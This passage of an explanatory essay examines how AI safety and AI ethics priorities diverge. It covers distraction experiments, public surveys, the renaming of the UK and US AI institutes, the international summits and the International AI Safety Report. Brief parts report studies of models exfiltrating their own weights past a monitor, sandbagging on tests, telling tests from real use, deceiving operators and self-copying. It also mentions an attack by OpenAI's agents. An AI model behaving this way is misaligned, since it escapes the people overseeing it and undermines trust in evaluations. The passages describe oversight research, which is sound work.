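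There is probably a social divide, but it is probably smaller than the 83.1 per cent figure makes it seem. Researchers in any field mostly write papers with colleagues who study the same thing, so it would help to know the same figure for two other neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and speech recognition.

None of this contradicts Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, because a field can cover many subjects and still consist of people who don't talk to each other. For example, one researcher might check whether a hiring program fails on CVs in an unfamiliar format, while another checks whether the same program gives women lower scores. Both might prevent someone from unfairly losing a job, yet they could go to different conferences and never have met.

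Roytburg and Miller introduce safety research as centred on existential risk and deceptive machines, but their keywords also catch work on content filters and unfamiliar data. Their safety camp may therefore include people with other concerns. They found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write together, but this doesn't show how many of the safety researchers worry about extinction.

### Do headlines about extinction distract people?

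*Nature*'s editors complained in a 2023 editorial that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its line that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Roytburg and Miller describe the general argument as one about limited talent, funding and attention. Attention is the easiest of the three to test.

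Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate problems or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how big their impact would be.

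The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

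"Not significant" here means not significant after a correction for the number of predictions tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many, a few will look true by chance, so they required stronger evidence for each.

The headlines made people take the existential threat more seriously, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harm mostly didn't fall, and in the first study they rose, which suggests that the headlines didn't distract people from immediate harm.

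The one exception is the −0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. After the correction, its *P* value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Such a small difference is not reason enough to dismiss the result, but the effect did not recur in the larger third study, where the estimate had the opposite sign. Half of the second sample was British and none of the third was, so the countries may differ, but chance seems the simpler explanation.

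Participants in every group of the third study, including the one that had just read about the end of humanity, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They gave both kinds of harm about the same score for impact if they happened. Extinction would presumably have the larger impact, so this result suggests that people don't use these scales very literally.

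So a few extinction headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias and fraud. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's press release that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

However, the experiment leaves out one important way distraction could happen. Newspaper space is limited, so an editor who prints five stories about extinction may drop five about benefits claimants. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines didn't replace anything. Participants could also give every harm the top score, whereas in ordinary life attention to one harm leaves less for others. And five headlines in one sitting are few compared with the years of coverage that all participants, including the control group, had already lived through.

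People who want the public to worry about extinction complain that the message doesn't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture rapid growth in technology. They say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They have a professional interest in better messages, but they would have been glad to find that warnings about extinction worked. If these warnings rarely hold people's attention, they are also unlikely to draw much of it away from present harms.

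### What worries people most

Open-ended answers are the best evidence of people's priorities, because a list of options can suggest a worry or leave one out. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025, and some of the questions were open-ended. The chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57 per cent rated the risks to society as high, and that the most common reason was that AI erodes human abilities and connections.

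According to New Space Economy (2025), a website that summarised Pew's results, 27 per cent of those who saw high risks mentioned lost abilities and connections, 18 per cent misinformation, 17 per cent a loss of human control, 11 per cent malicious uses such as scams, and 9 per cent lost jobs.

"Loss of human control" is the closest of these to existential risk, and it came almost level with misinformation. Some of the 17 per cent may have had extinction in mind, while others may have meant something milder, such as office software that nobody can overrule. Either way, they are a substantial minority, which suggests that some ordinary people do think about such things.

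Poll answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Only 9 per cent brought up jobs unprompted, but when Pew asked about them directly a year later, 71 per cent said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. The same applies to extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is easy to agree that something is a priority, and those voters could have said the same about ten other problems.

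The figures on jobs come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026. It also shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 52 per cent again in 2026. The open letters appeared in 2023, but that was also ChatGPT's first full year, so the survey can't separate the effect of frightening headlines from that of using a chatbot. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising, from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026.

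Privacy is another everyday worry. Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* reports a February 2026 survey in which 71 per cent held that view and 3 per cent expected their information to become more secure. In Britain, a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults by King's College London and Responsible AI UK found that 42 per cent deliberately limit how much they use AI, largely for privacy and security reasons. The British survey is useful because it asked about behaviour as well as feelings.

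The most detailed British evidence is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people conducted with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. It covered eight specific uses of AI, with a separate list of possible concerns for each. For software that assesses the risk of cancer from a scan, 64 per cent worried that professionals would rely on it too much. For robot carers, 82 per cent worried about the loss of human contact. For chatbots like ChatGPT, the top concern, chosen by 66 per cent, was that people would get worse at solving problems and thinking critically. This is close to what Americans told Pew in their own words.

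The averages hide differences between groups. Police use of facial recognition concerned 39 per cent of the public, but 57 per cent of Black respondents and 52 per cent of Asian respondents.

People also reported encountering online harms that AI might have produced, with 61 per cent saying they had come across false information, 58 per cent financial fraud and 58 per cent deepfakes. These are self-reports, and for each harm at least a fifth of people weren't sure whether AI had been involved. The institute discusses all of this under the heading of "AI safety", and asked no question about extinction.

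The survey's figures on awareness may matter more to the argument about distraction than those on worry. Some 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars, but only 18 per cent knew of AI that assesses who qualifies for welfare benefits. The likely reason is that such systems work out of sight and seldom make the news. Talk of extinction seems unlikely to be the main cause, since most other uses of AI were much better known. People can't worry about a system they have never heard of, but after a short description, 59 per cent said the use of AI in welfare decisions concerned them. That was up from 44 per cent two years earlier, although the institute advises caution with the comparison because the two samples differed.

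Across the surveys, people worry mainly about harms they could meet in everyday life. None of the surveys made respondents choose between extinction and a harm such as fraud, so they don't show exactly where extinction would rank. All of them also predate the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and the warnings that followed in September, and opinion may have changed since.

### Ministers are not survey respondents

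The most serious version of the complaint concerns how institutions divide their staff and money, which even a perfect experiment on newspaper readers could not test. A reader can worry about extinction and fraud at the same time, but a ministry with ten officials and one summit to prepare has to decide what they will work on, and a foundation that spends its whole budget on one problem has nothing left for another.

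The people who make those decisions also get their information differently from the public. Advisers brief them, lobbyists visit them, and well-known scientists talk to them. The public's answers are a poor guide to theirs, so it makes sense that *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed officials separately, in 2022 and 2023.

Public opinion could still limit the damage. Voters who care about jobs and scams give politicians a reason to keep working on them, whatever the heads of AI companies say. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't test that link. To find out whether a consumer regulator has lost investigators because of concern about extinction, someone would have to compare its budget and staff list from before and after that concern grew.

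## What do government AI safety institutes cover?

The British government described what its AI testing institute would cover when it founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and again fifteen months later, when it renamed it the AI Security Institute. The two descriptions differ most over bias.

### "All the risks"

Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

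The UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for early testing under the heading "Evaluation priorities". One was dual-use capabilities, such as help with hacking, chemical weapons or disinformation campaigns. Another was whether determined people could break a model's safeguards. The third was loss of control, which covered a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The fourth was societal impacts, which covered biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy.

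That is nearly every kind of harm people associate with AI, but "all the risks" meant only those from the most advanced systems. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden progress. A ten-year-old program that unfairly flags benefit claims for investigation would get little of its attention, because the program isn't advanced and its failures wouldn't surprise people familiar with such programs. The government also said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

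Within those limits, the staff did work on bias. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported two experiments in a description of its testing methods. In one, staff repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models and found that some still produced mostly non-white faces for the prompt "a poor white person".

For the other experiment, which was new, researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various hobbies, school subjects and personalities, then had a language model act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career. They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. When the same teenager had less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13 per cent of the time and historian 74 per cent.

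The institute chose careers because bad advice could cost someone earnings. But it prepared the work as a demonstration for the summit and warned that the demonstrations were not meant as robust research. One striking profile also can't show how large the effect is across all the others, but the work is still an example of a government body testing language models for class bias.

### A new name and three versions of the reason

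Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, caused controversy by stating that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change".

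Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. On the same day he told Parliament that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). A spokesperson for the department went further, telling the technology news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

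The spokesperson was wrong about bias. The founding paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's priorities, and the institute acted on them in the career-advice experiment.

Kyle's own wording is easier to defend. He told Parliament that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The work never centred on either, and bias was one item within one of four areas. By February 2024 the institute had singled out cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as the kinds of misuse that could do large-scale harm, and it planned to focus its social research on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the institute since it opened, said its focus had been on security from the start.

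Ruling out freedom of speech is stranger, because it wasn't among the four priorities of 2023. The closest item is disinformation, which appears in the founding paper as something malicious people might use AI to produce.

The renaming did change the remit, but it removed only a small and already shrinking part of the work. Whether that mattered depends on who else would do this work, which was the main worry of Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said that the government was abandoning risks it had "previously committed to tackling", and that it was unclear whether anybody still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. He had some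 reason to take the government's commitment literally, because the founding paper had said the institute's social research would build on the work of organisations including his own.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told UKTN that it was "simply incorrect" to leave bias and transparency out of the task of making AI safe, since people won't trust a system they can't examine. He argued that if government stops asking what data companies train their models on, the biggest internet platforms will decide this privately. His point about data goes beyond what Kyle announced, but it identifies a drawback of looking only at what a finished model can do.

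### What "security" still includes

Besides spying and weapons, Kyle kept fraud and child sexual abuse in the new remit and set up a criminal misuse team to work on them with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He also kept loss of control over AI. In his letter to Onwurah, he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

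So the institute doesn't select harms by size alone. The new team covers a criminal using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of £5,000, but not a bank's software refusing her a £5,000 loan because of her ethnicity, although she may be just as badly off. Only the first case involves a criminal, but "security" can't simply mean protection from criminals, because it also covers a model escaping human control, which needn't involve one.

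The AI Security Institute's research agenda is a better guide to what the institute covers than its name is. *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade body techUK (2025) summarised that May, has six risk areas.

| Area | What the researchers look for |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Whether a model helps people attack computer systems |
| Dual-use science | Whether scientific skill that is useful in a laboratory also helps someone do harm |
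| Criminal misuse | Whether a model assists with fraud and other crimes |
| Autonomous systems | Whether a model could act harmfully without meaningful human oversight |
| Societal resilience | What happens to jobs, services and infrastructure as AI spreads |
| Human influence | Whether AI can deceive, manipulate or subtly steer people |

To test for criminal misuse, the institute's researchers and their government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, including one about hiding embezzlement from auditors. They reworded the requests many times, gave them to a range of models, and had another language model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. These tests used single written questions, so they wouldn't show what a fraudster could get from a model over a long conversation.

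For autonomous systems, they built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while it finishes a legitimate job and another model watches for anything suspicious. They also study sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

Most of the old social remit went into the last two areas. The agenda includes plans to measure whether people who take an AI's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. In 2024 the institute asked whether a model gave poorer teenagers different career advice, whereas now it would ask whether people benefit from a model's career advice. A study could find that the advice helps on average but miss that it helps richer children more.

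The societal resilience team, new in 2025, focuses on AI that people encounter in ways they may be unable to control or consent to. A person applying for housing support fits that description. If the team found that a benefits chatbot gave far more wrong answers in a minority language, the finding would be about discrimination, even if the report called it unreliability. The agenda allows this kind of study but does not require it.

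The AI Security Institute's later work suggests that its interest in broader harms was real. When it introduced its societal resilience team, it wrote that chatbots had influenced young people toward self-harm and that AI tools were undermining learning in schools. In April 2026 it published a piece on making models less sycophantic. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control and another on societal impacts. Birtwistle feared that a whole range of social harms would go unaddressed, which seems to have happened to bias more than to the others.

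The institute covers more subjects than it used to, but its powers haven't grown to match. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but point out that it can't legally compel a company to hand over a model. It depends on companies' goodwill, an arrangement Cavanaugh and Camilleri think is under threat.

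By the end of November 2026, loss of control had become the UK institute's most prominent subject. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They remained "highly uncertain", but told him that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

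Burnham responded by asking the institute to publish proposals for international standards and by offering its expertise to other countries. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for an international compact "on AI safety". Kyle had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, but the prime minister was now using it, mainly to mean that people should stay in control of machines.

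### From safety to "Super Intelligence" in Washington

The American institute began in the same week as the British one, the day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its job was to develop standards for transparent, robust and reliable models, publish safety benchmarks and bring outside organisations together. More than 200 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, joined its consortium in 2024.

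This was a fairly broad idea of safety, since reliability and transparency matter to a bank customer as much as to a general. It didn't last long. President Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office, and on 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the tasks he gave the renamed centre were largely about national security.

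Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's later work supports his view, at least on testing. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It has also tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

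Another new name came in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported that Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a term he thought did more justice to the technology's promise. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at nearly everything. The order, however, defines it for now as whatever federal law already counts as AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The official term therefore also covers ordinary systems such as customer-service chatbots.

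The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its duties stayed much the same. NIST's CAISSI page describes it as industry's main point of contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list doesn't mention bias, privacy, consumer protection or loss of control, though "such as" means the tests could also cover loss of control.

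The centre is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task that does not appear in Kyle's description of the British institute. The same office therefore looks for dangers in American models and argues abroad against rules on the companies that make them. It could do both honestly, but a foreign regulator has reason to want a second opinion on its reassuring test results.

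### Elsewhere

Britain's model spread quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. These organisations don't all have the same task or powers.

| Body | Main concern | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ethical as well as safe use of AI, studied with Indian data and with India's social and linguistic diversity in mind | None to regulate; officials chose to work on standards and on identifying risks and damage |
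| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Trust in digital technology, the subject of the university centre it grew out of | None of its own; it works with the national media and communications authority |
| European Union's AI Office | General-purpose models on the European market, especially those that pose systemic risk | Can demand documents, test models, require changes and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover |

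India's wording differs most from that of the United States. The Indian institute's research is supposed to reflect the country's languages, so a model that works well in English and badly in Tamil falls within its remit, whereas the American centre would need a security reason to address the problem. Unlike the British and American institutes, the European office can force a company to cooperate.

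Not all governments have given up the word "safety". Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the name. France founded a national institute for AI evaluation and *sécurité* two weeks before Kyle's speech, but the French word can mean either safety or security, so the name is weak evidence of which one the government meant.

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", which probably suits members who disagree about both. They can still work together on how to test models, as they did in a July 2025 joint exercise on whether AI agents leak sensitive information.

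### Why security?

The founding paper already contained the best technical argument for the narrower British remit. Only governments can test for some national-security dangers, because the tests require secret knowledge. A university can't easily check whether a model's advice on nerve agents is correct, and shouldn't have the means to. Bias is much easier for outsiders to study, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in *Gender Shades* without security clearance.

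Voluntary access probably has the same effect. An AI company benefits from a weapons-related test of its model that it can't run alone, but it can check the model's career advice itself and may not want a government to publish the results.

This argument explains why security work came first, but not why bias had to be dropped. The same government made the argument about secret knowledge in 2023 and still listed bias as a priority. Studying sycophancy or emotional attachment to chatbots doesn't require secret knowledge either, yet the institute studies both. It is also better placed than universities to test for bias because it sees some models before the public does, while academics usually find out that a model steers poorer children toward lower-paid work only after the children have started using it.

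Kyle explained this as a division of labour. He told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. The department's spokesperson added that it was helping regulators keep up. Dividing the work this way is reasonable in principle, since a regulator can order a bank to change its lending software and the institute can't.

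Neither programme, as Kyle describes it, involves testing the most advanced models before release. A regulator usually encounters such a model inside somebody's product. If a bank, a landlord and a hospital all build on a model that works less well for speakers of a certain dialect, three regulators may each find a small local problem, and none of them may trace it to the model. The institute was well placed to do so, but Birtwistle complained that he couldn't tell who had been given that job.

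Politics explains the wording better than either of these. By mid-2024, "AI safety" had become a partisan phrase in the United States, as Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described. Companies had added guardrails to stop their products from repeating the internet's prejudices, but an overcorrected image generator could portray America's founding fathers as Black. People on the right took this as proof that AI was "woke". Elon Musk began to use "safety" to mean removing such guardrails, arguing that training a model to be polite trains it to lie.

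In the American case, Lutnick made the connection himself in his remark about censorship. The British evidence is circumstantial. Kyle announced the change in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. His department also disclaimed any interest in "freedom of speech", which makes more sense as a message to people who thought AI safety meant censorship than as a correction to the institute's published priorities. None of Kyle's statements mentions American pressure, but a minister would be unlikely to acknowledge it publicly.

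Even if Britain wanted to please Washington, it didn't copy the American change. It renamed its institute almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one, and it kept work on loss of control and a good deal of social research, neither of which is on Lutnick's list. Under either name, technical advantage probably explains most of what the British institute works on. But the press release didn't need to mention bias if the government only wanted to advertise its strength in testing for weapons and cyberattacks.

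## What have the AI summits and their scientific report counted as risk?

Governments have held four international summits on AI, and only the first had "safety" in its title. The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By New Delhi, ministers were naming hardly any harms, whether catastrophic or everyday.

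| Summit text | Harms it names | Who endorsed it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Bias, loss of privacy, disinformation, cyber and biological misuse, loss of control | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight, environmental damage | 27 countries and the EU | China |
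| Paris, 2025 | Digital divides, market concentration, threats to reliable information | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Unequal access, AI's demand for energy and natural resources | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None of the leading AI powers |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Participants in the Bletchley summit counted ordinary harms as risks in their declaration, although critics attacked the summit for ignoring them. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and that it posed significant risks there. They listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues that needed attention, and called all of them "critically important". They then turned to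 the most advanced models and the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", without using the words "extinction" or "existential".

The critics had a better case about what the governments promised to do. For everyday harms, such as biased software turning a family down for a flat, the governments welcomed work already under way elsewhere. Their own agenda covered only frontier AI, where they would build shared evidence and develop policies to match the risks.

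Kamala Harris challenged that order of priorities on the summit's first day, in her London speech defining AI safety more broadly. She asked whether it isn't existential for an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, or the family of a young father whom police wrongly jail because of biased facial recognition.

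Harris wasn't using "existential" in the researchers' sense, but her argument works without the word. Losing your health care is a disaster for you no matter how many other people keep theirs, and such harms were already happening, while nobody had yet lost control of a superintelligent machine. Her argument is a good reason to work on both kinds of harm, but it doesn't help much with dividing a budget between them, because that also depends on how likely the larger disaster is and whether anyone can prevent it.

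Six months later in Seoul, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) recorded the view of the leaders of ten countries and the EU that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "inter-related goals". The next day, a larger group of ministers described two abilities that could make a model a "severe" risk in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). One was giving terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and the other was evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out thresholds for such risks and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

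The same ministers promised to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks" and mentioned privacy, human rights and AI's environmental footprint. But neither Seoul text contains the word "bias" or "discrimination". The closest reference is a remark that safety tests should take account of different cultures and languages.

MLex (2024) reported that China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, attended the ministers' meetings in Seoul but was not part of the agreements. Brazil and Ireland also dropped off the list of endorsing countries, while Mexico and New Zealand joined it.

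### Why "action", and why two governments refused

France wanted its summit to produce more than warnings, and one aim was "public interest AI", meaning systems that serve the public and not only the companies that sell them. The summit's statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Business Standard reported its emphasis on a rights-based approach, on inequality and on helping developing countries build their own capacity. The signatories also wanted to avoid market concentration and to keep working on threats to reliable information. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, but set no thresholds for severe risk and didn't mention weapons or models that escape oversight.

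The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. So Britain objected partly because the statement had too little about danger.

The US objection was closer to the opposite. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. But he also raised harms of his own. He accused foreign adversaries of using AI to censor speech and spy on people, and he wanted American systems to be free of "ideological bias". Most of the dangers he worried about come from governments, including those that regulate AI. Anyone who holds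 that view will see a long official list of AI harms as adding to the danger.

### New Delhi and the case that exclusion is a risk

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India put "impact" in the summit's name because it wanted to talk about what AI could do for development. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), earlier summits had concentrated on frontier risks and safeguards, and India "widened the lens" to economic growth and social inclusion.

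The declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted covers a wider range of subjects. Its seven pillars include skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, but "risk", "harm" and "safety" don't appear at all, and neither do "privacy", "bias" or "human rights". The section on secure and trusted AI refers to "potential security aspects" without naming any.

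Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, told reporters that safety and trust were "at the centre", according to Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. But they make up only one of the New Delhi declaration's seven pillars, and that pillar supports voluntary measures led by industry. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, and the total later reached 91 countries and organisations, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Its undemanding wording probably helped, because a government that had declined to sign the Paris summit's statement could sign this one without accepting that AI was causing harm or promising to act.

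In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready for the technology. He also calls for fair access to data and computing power. The report estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

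People without access to AI miss its benefits and avoid some of its risks, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but exclusion can also harm them in at least two ways. One is dependence. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) warned that a handful of Western countries and China do most of the research on general-purpose AI, and that the rest of the world could come to rely on them. It also warned that if hospitals or banks all use the same few systems, one fault could disrupt them all at once. A country that can neither build nor inspect those systems would have little choice but to wait for a foreign company to fix the fault.

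Models also work less well in languages that are rare in their training data. If a nurse asks a chatbot in Hausa about a dose and gets a wrong answer that she would not have got in English, that is a safety failure by almost any definition, and it happened because the developers gave little thought to people like her.

Neither argument covers everything New Delhi put under inclusion. Cheaper computing and better vocational training are worthwhile, but if the lack of them counts as an AI risk, then so does nearly every shortage in a poor country. The declaration mostly makes this looser case about sharing benefits, though it could have named specific dangers such as dependence or unequal error rates. The concern predates the New Delhi summit, since the Bletchley and Seoul texts had both mentioned digital divides.

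### From thirteen risks to eight

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The report covered a broad range of risks from the beginning. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), included bias, privacy, the environment and a "global AI divide". The first full edition, in January 2025, covered thirteen risks, and the second, in February 2026, covers eight.

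| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global research divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

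In a footnote to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge its narrower scope, giving bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the previous edition also addressed. The footnote doesn't mention the research divide or market concentration, which no longer have their own sections either. Those two topics matter most to the argument about dependence, so the edition that Vaishnaw introduced has less on his subject than the previous one.

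Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation. His reasons are that the Report can be most useful on emerging risks, where the science is least settled, and that other bodies, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations, can assess the rest.

The first reason, that some harms are too well understood to need another international review, explains some of the cuts but not all of them. The 2025 report classed biased outputs and privacy violations as already well established harms, along with scams and non-consensual sexual images. By that reasoning, scams and sexual deepfakes should have been cut too, but the 2026 report kept them, even though it says that evidence of harm from AI-generated media is now robust. Bias was also less settled than this reasoning implies, since the 2025 report described new research that had found subtler forms of it. The 2025 report also said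 that nobody had yet found *widespread* privacy violations from general-purpose AI, an uncertainty that an expert panel might look into.

So the division of labour is probably the better explanation, and it's sensible as long as somebody does the rest of the work. British ministers gave a similar reason when their institute stopped working on bias, and there too it was not clear who had taken over that work.

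The Report still covers harms other than catastrophes. On jobs, it found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. It also added a heading for human autonomy, where it discusses early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. The same heading covers companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom become lonelier. This is very close to what British and American survey respondents had said worried them most.

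Of the eight risks, only loss of control is mainly about the kind of future people associate with extinction. Both editions of the report judged that the AI systems of their day lacked the abilities for it. The 2026 edition added that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. It considered evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

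### Is a safe model the same as safety?

About a week after the 2025 edition came out, Roel Dobbe, who studies engineering and public policy at Delft University of Technology, responded with *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). He objected less to which harms the report covered than to where it located their causes. His ideas come from system safety, a discipline that has dealt with accidents in software-controlled systems for decades.

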